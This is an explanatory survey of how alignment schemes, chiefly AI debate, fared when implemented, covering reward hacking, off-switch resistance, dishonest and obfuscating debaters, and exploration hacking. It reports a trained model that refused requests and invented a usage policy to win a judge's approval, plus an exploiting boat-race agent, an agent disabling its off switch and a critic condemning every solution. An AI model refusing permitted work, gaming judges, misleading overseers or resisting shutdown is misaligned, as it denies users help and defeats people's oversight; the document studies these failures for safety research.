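# What broke when theoretical alignment schemes were implemented in real machine learning systems

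## What the schemes promise and how a promise is checked

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems do what their designers and users intend. Much of this work is experimental, but several of the best-known proposals began as an argument or a theorem that a system designed a certain way would be honest, defer to people, avoid needless damage, or let a person switch it off. Researchers proposed five such schemes between 2010 and 2019: debate, iterated amplification, assistance games, impact penalties and utility indifference. Researchers have since implemented all five in working machine learning systems, from agents in simulated worlds a few squares across to large language models, and the systems have not always learned what the arguments led people to expect.

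### Policies, rewards and reward hacking

In this literature, an agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose them. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers. A language model also has a policy, and its actions are the words it writes.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. If r₀, r₁, r₂, … are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, the optimal policy is the one with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … . Many theorems about safe agents are about this optimal policy, but the policy that training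 produces is, with luck, only nearly as good.

The rules of a game supply the reward, but no such rules exist for helpful or tactful replies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason human feedback displaced hand-written rewards. In RL from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs and say which they prefer, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. RL then trains the policy to score well with the reward model while keeping it close to the model it started from. A model can also do the human raters' work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises outputs according to a written list of rules, and the results are used in further training.

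All of these rewards are proxies for what people want, and reward hacking occurs when a policy raises the proxy without producing more of what people want. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as training that drives the policy towards responses with high predicted reward but no correspondingly high true utility. Padded or repetitive answers are a mild case. A worse case is output that passes a check without solving the problem. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) covers this case by defining reward hacking as manipulating the evaluation to appear successful.

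The simplest illustrations come from gridworlds, small simulated worlds of square cells. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a boat race in which the agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. Stepping back and forth on a single tile earns as many points as sailing round the track. Each gridworld in the paper therefore has two scoring rules. The agent receives the reward function but never observes the performance function, which scores what the designers wanted, in this case laps. Using two rules separates the intended property, which is what the theory says the finished system will do, from the trained behaviour, which is what the system does when tested after training.

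### The five proposals

A human judge may overlook a subtle flaw in an AI system's answer, and training on the judge's verdicts will then reward flawed answers. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two systems argue against each other before the judge. The promise is that with the best play both will give honest, useful information, even on questions far beyond the judge's ability. Other tasks, such as designing a transit system, are too big for one person to perform or grade, so there is no reliable training signal. In iterated amplification, proposed in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), a person splits a hard question into easier ones for copies of the model to answer, and the model learns from the combined answer. The cycle repeats until, if all goes well, the model approximates an enormous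 team of such people and has learned their aims along with their skills. People often misstate their goals, and a machine that treats a misstated goal as final will pursue it even when doing so harms them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines an assistance game, in which the human and the machine receive the same reward but only the human knows what it is. The machine should therefore do best by learning from the human and, under some conditions, by letting the human switch it off. A reward for carrying a box across a room does not mention the vase in the way, and nobody can list every such object beforehand. An impact penalty, in the general form given in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), subtracts from the reward a measure of how far the agent has disturbed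 the world. The promise is an agent that completes its task without needless side effects. If overseers can destroy an AI system with a detonator, the system has a reason to seize the detonator. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) suggests adjusting the system's rewards so that it gains nothing from either causing or preventing the overseers' intervention.

Debate and amplification change where the training signal comes from, while assistance games, impact penalties and utility indifference change what the agent is rewarded for. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) proposes a successor to utility indifference called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories. Such an agent may prefer one course of events to another only if both last equally long, so it should have no preference for a later shutdown over an earlier one.

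### From an argument to a measurement

Testing a promise of this sort takes five steps. Researchers define the property, then show that an ideal system has it under stated assumptions. They replace the ideal human, world and optimiser with whatever is available in the laboratory. They then train a policy and measure what it does. A gap between the promise and the evidence can arise at any of these steps.

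A gap between what a scheme promises and what is checked can open as early as the definition. Leike and colleagues wanted agents that neither seek nor avoid interruption, meaning an outside intervention that stops an agent or overrides its action. They scored this by counting the agent's reward only on episodes without an interruption. They concede that the score is an imperfect approximation and can break down if the agent knows in advance whether an interruption is coming. Honesty is just as hard to define. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) define it as giving correct answers, and they acknowledge that a research paper made up of true but subtly misleading claims might pass their checks.

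The argument depends on assumptions, often about people. Debate rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question to be settled setting by setting. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) prove that a robot never loses by leaving its off switch under human control, provided that the human presses it exactly when the robot's plan would do more harm than good. If the human is sufficiently error-prone, the robot's incentive to leave the human in control can disappear. Other assumptions concern the machine. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume that the agent knows the true model of its world. When such assumptions fail in a real system, the proofs are still valid but don't apply to that system.

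Experiments use stand-ins for the idealised parts of a theory, and the choice of stand-in determines how much a result can show. Iterated amplification calls for a human to split up questions, but in the first experiments a hand-coded algorithm did this. Christiano and colleagues state that their results therefore don't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks. Debate requires a judge who is much less capable than the debaters, and experimenters have mostly had to create that difference artificially. Shah and colleagues describe two ways to do this. The first is to hide information from the judge, for instance by letting only the debaters read the text under discussion. The judge then lacks facts but can reason as well as before, whereas a superhuman system might also reason better than its judge and be more persuasive. The second is to use a weaker language model as the judge,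 but a weak model may be unable to follow the arguments at all, which makes its verdicts a very noisy training signal.

A test of debate also needs a task that is too hard for ordinary human feedback alone but easy enough for the models to start learning.

The schemes' promises also depend on the optimiser finding an optimal policy, a condition that is easy to underrate. The theory of assistance games describes the best pair of policies, one for the human and one for the robot, assuming the two can coordinate perfectly beforehand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn, in the paper that defined these games, that finding this pair is not the same as solving the game in a real implementation. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) likewise state in *Conservative Agency*, a paper on impact penalties, that they are concerned with the consequences of the optimal policy.

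### A policy that is almost optimal

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent working in a warehouse can block its own off switch. One policy never blocks the switch and earns 10.0 per episode on average. Another always blocks it and earns 9.9. Every other policy earns less than 9.9. A theorem stating that the optimal policy never blocks the off switch would be true, but it wouldn't reassure anyone working beside the machine, because it covers only the policy that earns 10.0. The policy that always blocks the switch is 99 per cent as good by the only standard that training applies.

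Training may well end up at the policy that always blocks the switch. Suppose also (the numbers are again invented) that reward varies from episode to episode with a standard deviation of 2. Even a direct comparison of the two policies would then need about 3,200 episodes of each before a difference of 0.1 reached twice its standard error. RL algorithms do not usually make such comparisons. They change the network a little at a time, in whichever direction seems to raise the reward. If an agent that blocks the switch half the time gets a reward of only 9.0, because it wastes steps dithering, then small moves away from constant blocking can lower the reward, and training that starts near the blocking policy can stay near it.

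A stronger theorem would cover every policy within some margin of the best. With a margin of 0.1, it would be false. With a margin of 0.05, it would hold in the warehouse, but it would help only if training could find a policy that close to the best.

For this reason, Buhl and three colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute deliberately argue about near-optimal systems. Their paper sketches a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, for an AI system that does research and is trained by debate. The safety case makes four claims. First, training has reached an approximate equilibrium, in which neither debater could gain much by changing its policy. Second, in any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases. Third, the error rate stays below a somewhat larger bound once the system is in use, because training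 continues. Fourth, that many errors cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome in that setting.

They see a major gap in the claim about training. A model might never try certain winning arguments, so training would never reinforce them. This failure is called exploration hacking, and nobody yet has a dependable way to rule it out. They do not think the sketch currently supports a strong argument for safety.

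Alarming theorems have the same limitation as reassuring ones. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses results showing that agents with optimal policies tend to avoid permanent shutdown, since shutdown closes off their other options. Those results do not establish that a trained agent resists shutdown, just as the warehouse theorem does not establish that one permits it. In both cases, someone has to examine how the trained agent behaves.

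### Measurement, and what counts as an implementation

Debate experiments commonly measure how often the judge arrives at the right answer. This is worth knowing, but debate promises honest debaters, and a judge can arrive at the right answer even when a debater is dishonest. The successor to utility indifference has a measure closer to what the scheme promises. Its Neutrality score is highest for a policy that is equally likely to bring about each possible episode length.

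A score that combines safety with task success can also hide unsafe behavior. In one of Leike and colleagues' gridworlds, an agent's tendency to disable its off switch changed the plotted results by only 4 points, while reaching the goal was worth 50. Because their performance functions reward success as well as safety, an agent that does nothing and harms nothing may score lower than one that finishes the task unsafely. They also point out that a set of tests can reveal a problem, but passing them all does not prove that there is none.

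A scheme counts as implemented once somebody has trained a system with it or run its procedure with real people or real models. Having two off-the-shelf language models argue before a human judge counts, even if nobody trained them to debate, because it tests whether the judge can use what the debaters say. Calculations from a mathematical model's equations are not enough. For example, *The Off-Switch Game* plots how a robot's incentive to defer varies with its own uncertainty and with the human's mistakes, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues computed those curves from formulas and did not test a robot.

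Not every implementation failed. One of the two agents that Leike and colleagues trained ignored interruptions, as theory had predicted, after they made a small change to its code. Iterated amplification learned its toy problems almost as fast as ordinary training on the correct answers. In other cases, a property held only partly, or the experimenters measured something close to it instead of the property itself.

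## Debate without debate training: does it help judges find the truth?

In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, two agents see the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge picks a winner. The judge is told, for example, to choose whoever said the most useful true thing. One agent's win is the other's loss. Nobody assigns the agents a side, and they may give the same answer. After training, users can skip the debate and take the first answer.

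"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The two never discuss the beaches or the merits of Hawaii, and an agent that switches its answer halfway loses. A debate can be short because it follows one path through the tree of all possible arguments. That path is good evidence about the rest of the tree only if both players would have taken a better one had it existed.

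Irving and colleagues hope that if lying is harder than refuting a lie, both agents will be honest at every Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither agent can gain by changing only its own. They also hope that training will get close to such an equilibrium and stay there. In an unstable run, agents might learn honesty, forget how to answer liars, and then start losing to them.

### What the PSPACE result says

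The theoretical support for debate comes from computational complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. Alone, H can solve the problems in the class P. If an agent may first offer a piece of evidence x for H to check, H can settle questions of the form "is there an x for which H(q, x) = 1?", which make up the class NP. If an opponent may answer with y, the question becomes "is there an x such that H(q, x, y) = 1 for every y?" Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". When the number of turns may grow polynomially, the game covers PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Irving and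 colleagues prove that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge that reaches the right answer when both debaters play optimally.

For example, suppose the question is how many primes there are below 2²⁰, a little over a million. Alice states the total and the number in the lower half of the range, and the judge subtracts to get her figure for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half in two, and Bob again picks the half with the error. After twenty halvings, Alice is defending a claim about a single number, which the judge tests for primality. If her original total was wrong, she loses, and the judge has only had to do some subtraction and one primality test. A weak judge can therefore supervise answers that it could neither find nor check unaided, because each player benefits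 from showing it the other's mistakes.

Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and don't expect machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. The analogy relies on some generous assumptions. As *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) points out, the theorem gives both debaters unlimited computing power, which ensures that Bob always knows which half contains the error. It also assumes that the judge H has no prejudices, whereas people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. Irving and colleagues infer that debate works above some threshold of judging ability, but leave open whether people are above it. A debater can also mislead a judge by how it frames true evidence, a problem that *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) examines. Finally, the theorem describes optimal play without explaining how agents would learn it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026)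 argues that research on supervising stronger systems should centre on learning.

### Six pixels of a digit

The first implementation used pictures instead of language. Irving and colleagues trained two small neural networks as judges on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. One learned to recognise a digit from 6 randomly chosen inked pixels, and the other from 4. On their own, they were right 59.4% and 48.2% of the time. In the game, two players saw the whole image and each named a digit, with one assigned to be honest and the other to lie. The players took turns revealing inked pixels, and the judge chose whichever of the two digits fit those pixels better.

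Accuracy rose to 88.9% with 6 pixels and 85.2% with 4. Much of this gain depended on making the liar name a digit in advance. When the liar didn't have to, and won if the judge chose any wrong digit, accuracy fell to 74.4% and 59.7%. The lies that still worked mostly passed a digit off as an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect the rules are the cause, since an honest player may reveal only ink and so can't show the judge a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

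Neither player had learned to debate. Both chose their pixels by Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations of a game before each move (here, 10,000), and both could consult the judge freely while searching. This is close to the optimal play the theorem assumes. The result supports the claim about lying, but the setting makes lying difficult, because players can mislead only by choosing which real pixels to reveal. The comparison is also with random pixels, so some of the gain may come from having informative pixels picked by a player who has seen the image.

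### The flaw that neither debater can find

A dishonest debater has many more ways to mislead a judge in natural language. *Writeup* describes debates that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran at OpenAI in late 2019, with people as both debaters and judges. The questions were short physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The debaters understood the physics and the judges did not. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

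Free-form debates failed even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, steered attention away from the weak parts of their case, and exploited ambiguity. In one debate "the iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with its air, depending on which claim was under attack. The team responded by making each round narrow the dispute to a single claim, and by adding cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy answers without seeing the later arguments, so it can't choose a definition to suit them, and a debater who shifts definitions ends up contradicting it. With AI debaters this only requires rerunning the model on an earlier transcript. With people the team had to approximate it, for instance by replaying the debate from the point of disagreement.

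These changes did not fix one failure, which *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) named the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater presents a long argument containing a small number of errors. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows where the errors are. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong, which a dishonest debater could also say about a long argument that is sound.

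If a 100-step argument has one flaw that neither debater can locate, a judge who has time to check one step will find the flaw 1% of the time, and would have to check 50 steps to have an even chance. A judge who started out thinking that a sound argument and a flawed one were equally likely should raise the probability of the sound one from 50% to only about 50.3% after seeing one step pass. Training on such verdicts would reward the dishonest debater in 99 out of 100 debates over flawed arguments like this one.

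Such arguments are not hard to make. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and argues first that A is true and second that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false, but neither debater knows which, because neither knows whether A is true. The dishonest debater then splits each of the two claims in the same way. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, and any of them could be the single false one. Barnes and Christiano built arguments of this general kind for every physics question they were studying. They don't report how often judges fell for them, and the team had not systematically tried them on other experts, so the evidence shows that the strategy is available but not how often it would win.

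Real debaters' limited computing power undercuts the reading of the PSPACE result that had made debate attractive. In the primes example, Bob could always name the half with the error because the theorem assumes he can count the primes himself. Barnes and Christiano conclude that with real debaters, one can trust roughly only the conclusions that the debaters could have verified with their own computing resources. For a problem that small, they note, both sides might as well write out their entire proof and have a model trained to imitate a human checker read all of it.

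### Two replies, and what each assumes

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, turn that last observation into a protocol. One debater writes out every step of the reasoning in a form a person could check. The other reads all of it and names a step that is wrong, and a person judges only that step. For the 100-step argument, the opponent has to examine all 100 steps, which is feasible for a machine, while the person examines one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can always win with a modest amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computation, and that the number of human judgements stays constant however long the reasoning is.

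Human judgements are rarely so clear-cut, so a second version allows for disagreement among raters. In one example, a model reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out one study as badly flawed. It must also predict what share of human raters would agree with that decision, say three quarters. If the opponent objects, the organisers ask raters, and the model wins if the share who agree is close enough to its prediction. This version needs more human checks when the conclusion is more sensitive to small shifts in opinion.

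The new assumption is that a complete, human-checkable argument exists and is short enough to write down. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this may fail because reasoning that is short in a model's own terms can become impossibly long once every step has to make sense to a person. The debaters must also be able to predict human judgements very accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the guarantee still holds when human judgements are sometimes wrong.

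*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the original idea of exploring only a small part of a large argument, but changes the opponent's task. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, gives each one a probability of being true, instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. A person judges the last subclaim. Alice's reward grows with the size of Bob's error, but only if she was right about its direction.

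Bob can say that each step of the 100-step argument is 99% likely to be true. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she will almost certainly pick a true step, for which Bob's estimate is off by only one percentage point. She therefore gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw nobody can find. The general theorem is that Bob can always find probabilities good enough to keep Alice's gains small, using little more computation than she does, provided that she splits her claim into only a few pieces at a time.

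The protocol assumes that the honest prover's argument is stable. Suppose each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion then changes with probability at most ρ × ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies support. Flaws in a quarter of the favourable studies, which is a sixth of all the studies, would remove the majority, so ρ is 4. A chain of 100 steps that must all hold has a ρ of 100, because a 1% chance of error at each step breaks the chain every time if no two errors ever coincide. An honest prover whose best argument is a fragile chain may lose, because the protocol can't distinguish that chain from an obfuscated one. The protection against dishonest provers doesn't need stability. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the first version's definition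 of stability.

Both protocols therefore exclude some honest arguments to stop dishonest ones. Doubly-efficient debate excludes honest arguments that are too long to write out, and prover-estimator debate excludes those that depend on every step being right.

### Reading tests with a hidden passage

In 2022, researchers began to measure how much real judges gain from listening to real debaters. Most of their experiments assign one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one, so they don't test whether debaters would choose to be honest.

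The early studies used QuALITY, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions about long passages. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues asked people who knew a passage to write a convincing case for the correct answer and another for a wrong one. Judges who had not read the full passage then chose between the two answers, and the arguments did not help them. The group added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), but judges did about as well without any arguments as with both rounds.

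The next study had better debaters and longer exchanges. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues hired about half of New York University's debating team. Only the debaters could read the story, but they could show the judge quotations that the system verified as genuine. A judge who guessed would be right half the time, Michael explains in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*.

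Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for one answer unopposed. The expert argues for the wrong answer half the time. Consultancy stands in for ordinary human feedback, where a person hears only the model's case. Judges were more accurate with debate and needed less information to decide.

Human debaters were more skilled than the AI debaters in the study. When humans did the arguing, judges were more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. Accuracy in consultancies fell because a judge who always believed the consultant would be right half the time, so more persuasive consultants move accuracy closer to 50%. In a debate, a persuasive debater arguing for the wrong answer faces a persuasive opponent. Many errors in the human consultancies came from consultants who obscured the relevant evidence, according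 to the summary in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026).

Akbir Khan and colleagues then replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), again keeping the text from the judges. Debates between stronger models helped both weaker models and people find the right answer, and making the debaters more persuasive raised the judges' accuracy further. This is consistent with the theory, though someone worried about persuasive AI might have expected the opposite.

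### Why hiding the text may flatter debate

Hiding the passage from the judge simulates a gap in ability, but it also changes the judge's job. If a question turns on one sentence in a story, the honest debater can quote that sentence and the judge has the answer. Debate then works as a way of looking things up. It would work much less well if the answer depended on a subtle step in an argument, because no system can verify such a step the way it can verify a quotation. The judge also starts near 50% accuracy, which leaves a lot of room to improve.

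Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) also note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage over consultancy on QuALITY weakens when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that some of the gain was evidence retrieval. Still, hiding the text reflects a real difficulty, because people have to supervise systems that know things they don't, and nobody can read everything a model has read.

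In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues also tested debate on tasks without hidden texts, including mathematics, programming and logic problems that the weaker model acting as judge could see in full. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on these tasks. Debate had no consistent benefit over asking the judge for the answer, and it could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Kenton and colleagues suggested that one possible reason is that developers had tuned these models to answer questions directly, and judging a debate may be unfamiliar to them.

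### When a critic helps a judge who sees everything

Elasky and colleagues investigated what distinguishes the successes from the failures. In their setup, one model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its solution. A critic, which is the same model in another role, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. Neither debater has to defend a claim it considers false. The consultancy baseline is the same setup without the critic, so the consultant defends its own solution. This avoids a weakness of the older baseline, in which the consultant often had to argue for an answer it would never have given.

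They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver must infer the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. Their score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. They also examined transcripts to see how often the judge worked through the solution itself before reaching a correct verdict.

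| Task | Debater and judge | Change in score, consultancy to debate | Judge checked for itself: consultancy, then debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Grid puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
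| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings, where the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less than it did without a critic. It tended to summarise the critic's opinion and treat it as evidence. In all five pairings, models were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage did not predict where debate would help.

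Where debate worked, it mainly reduced how often judges approved wrong solutions, by between 7 and 10 percentage points. The rate at which they rejected correct solutions changed little. Approving wrong solutions is the error that matters most for training, because it rewards the model for producing them.

Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence has limits. There were only five pairings, and in each one the two conditions either both held or both failed, so nobody can tell which condition is responsible for the gain, or whether both merely come with more capable models. The size of the gain also depends on the wording of the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, the first pairing's gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3.

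Almost all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, and the judge gave the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases. In the PSPACE argument, however, debate gets its power from many alternating turns, each narrowing the dispute. These experiments support having a second opinion, but they offer no evidence that a judge benefits from the long exchange the theorem needs. This may be because the tasks were easy enough for a single criticism to settle.

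### People and models as judges

Carro and colleagues tried debate on factual questions about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules) and supersonic airliners. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. The model had no hidden passage to quote from and no privileged access to the answers. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading the debate.

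The study involved 507 people across five experiments. In the plain debate condition, judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.028, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time). These judges started below 50% because the experimenters had deliberately recruited about half of the participants from people with a false belief about the general topic. Consultancy did not help, with accuracy going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Even after the gain, the debate judges were not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and their error rate of about two in five is too high for supervising a powerful system.

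Combining judges' votes helped somewhat. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and gave more weight to confident votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

They also asked whether a debate corrects the wider misconception behind a wrong answer. Some participants, for instance, read a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s and then answered a different question, about an accident in 2000. Accuracy on the second question was 58.4%, against 50.6% before the debate. Carro and colleagues describe this as a benefit that transfers, and note that the final accuracy was almost the same as in the plain debate condition. Their statistics don't establish that the benefit transfers. The test against chance gave p = 1.0 after correction for multiple comparisons,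 and the 95% confidence interval for the final accuracy, 49% to 67%, includes 50%. The comparison with the plain debate condition is too imprecise to show whether the two are similar, since the true difference could plausibly be more than ten points either way.

Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of model judges. When they started from their own knowledge, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and appeared to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the second change was not quite significant. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. In other trials, the experimenters told models beforehand to hold a true or a false belief. Debate then made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly more accurate if it had started with the true belief, but less accurate if it had started with the false one, which debate should have helped it correct. Those trials are hard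 to interpret, because a model may keep its assigned belief just to follow the instruction.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Unlike the human judges, the larger models probably knew most of the relevant facts already, so debate could add little. That would make the human result closer to the hidden-passage experiments, except that these judges had no certified quotations and had to decide which debater's facts to believe. Another possibility, which also fits the results of Kenton and colleagues, is that debate works best when the gap in ability between judge and debaters is moderate, so that the judge needs help but can still follow the debate. The human result is harder to explain this way, because people were presumably the judges furthest from the debaters in ability and they still benefited. Carro and colleagues did not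 vary this gap directly, and people differ from small language models in many other ways.

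## Training models to win debates

Almost all of those debaters were people, or language models that hadn't been trained to debate. But debate was originally proposed as a training method. Irving and colleagues regard alignment as a problem to solve during training, because a finished agent's incentives are hard to change. In their scheme, a model debates copies of itself, and the judge's verdict is the reward. This is self-play, the method behind the strongest Go programs.

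The proposal is meant to make opening answers more accurate, because an opponent can expose a bad one, and to make the debaters honest in their attacks and rebuttals as well as their answers. The first can happen without the second. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about work at Google DeepMind, Brown-Cohen and Kenton want a critic that behaves like a highly motivated defence lawyer. They accept that it may lie, since they use only the opening answer after training.

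Under the rules Irving and colleagues proposed, no debater has to lie, and none earns a reward just for fooling the judge. The researchers who later trained debaters dropped these conditions. Some assigned one debater the wrong answer, and others rewarded a critic whenever the judge rejected the answer, even if it was right. Their experiments can show whether answers or verdicts improve, but they give at least one debater a standing reason to mislead the judge.

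### Self-play on assigned sides

Anthropic (2023) trained debaters with RL on QuALITY, the reading test whose passages the judge cannot see, but judges did not become significantly more accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) got the first positive result, also on QuALITY, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Their debaters were copies of the small open-weight model Llama 3 8B. At each turn the model wrote two versions of a speech, the debate continued from both, and training favoured the version that left the judge more confident in the speaker's side. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, tuned on earlier human verdicts. Without this tuning, it agreed with a consultant arguing unopposed 72% of the time.

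Judges were 4 percentage points more accurate with fully trained debaters than with the same model before self-play. Training the model as a consultant produced no such gain. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the passage as before. Debaters' success with the training judge had a correlation of 0.98 with their success with GPT-4o, which was not used in training. For consultants, the correlation was 0.51. This suggests that the debaters learned to present useful evidence, while the consultants learned the quirks of one judge.

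The debaters' replies to each other did little to improve the judge's accuracy. The judge was right 77% of the time with debate and 75% of the time after reading arguments from two consultants who had not seen each other's case. One-turn debates, which left no room for replies, were as useful to the judge as two-turn debates. Because the experimenters assigned the answers, the study measured the judge's accuracy, not whether training improves a model's own answers.

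### Better solutions, worse verdicts

A model has to write its own answers before anyone can test whether they improve. If it trains against a judge without an opponent, it may learn to deceive the judge instead of improving its answers. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained another small Llama model on the scores of a judge that reasons before scoring. The model learned to refuse the user's request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and add its own assessment that the refusal was appropriate. This fooled other judges too. In a creative writing test judged by GPT-4.1, the model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

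In 2026 a small team tested a protocol called propose-critique-decide, which adds an opponent. A proposer solves a competition mathematics problem, a critic attacks the solution, and a judge rules on whether it is valid. In a longer version, the proposer replies and the critic then makes a closing statement. The proposer and critic were both copies of Qwen3-30B, and the judge was the weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The team also trained a proposer with no critic, which they expected to do worst, and one rewarded using the true answers, which they expected to do best.

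With the weak judge, debate fell between the two, as the team had hoped. Solutions to new problems became more accurate during training, but the judge's verdicts got worse. After about 50 training steps of the longer version, the judge agreed with the true answers much less often, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In the longer version, it often began by agreeing with the proposer, then declared the solution wrong in its closing statement.

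Solutions improved even as the judge deteriorated because this kind of RL uses the verdicts to compare attempts at the same problem. The model attempts each problem eight times, and training favours the attempts that score above the average of the eight. Solutions can therefore improve as long as the judge accepts correct ones more often than wrong ones.

As an invented example, suppose that 70 out of 100 solutions are correct, and that the judge at first accepts 60 of the correct ones and 10 of the wrong ones, so it is right 80% of the time. Once the critic becomes more aggressive, the judge accepts only 21 correct solutions and 2 wrong ones. Its accuracy falls to 49%, about chance, but a correct solution is still more than four times as likely as a wrong one to earn a reward. If the critic won every debate, however, all eight attempts would score zero and the proposer would learn nothing.

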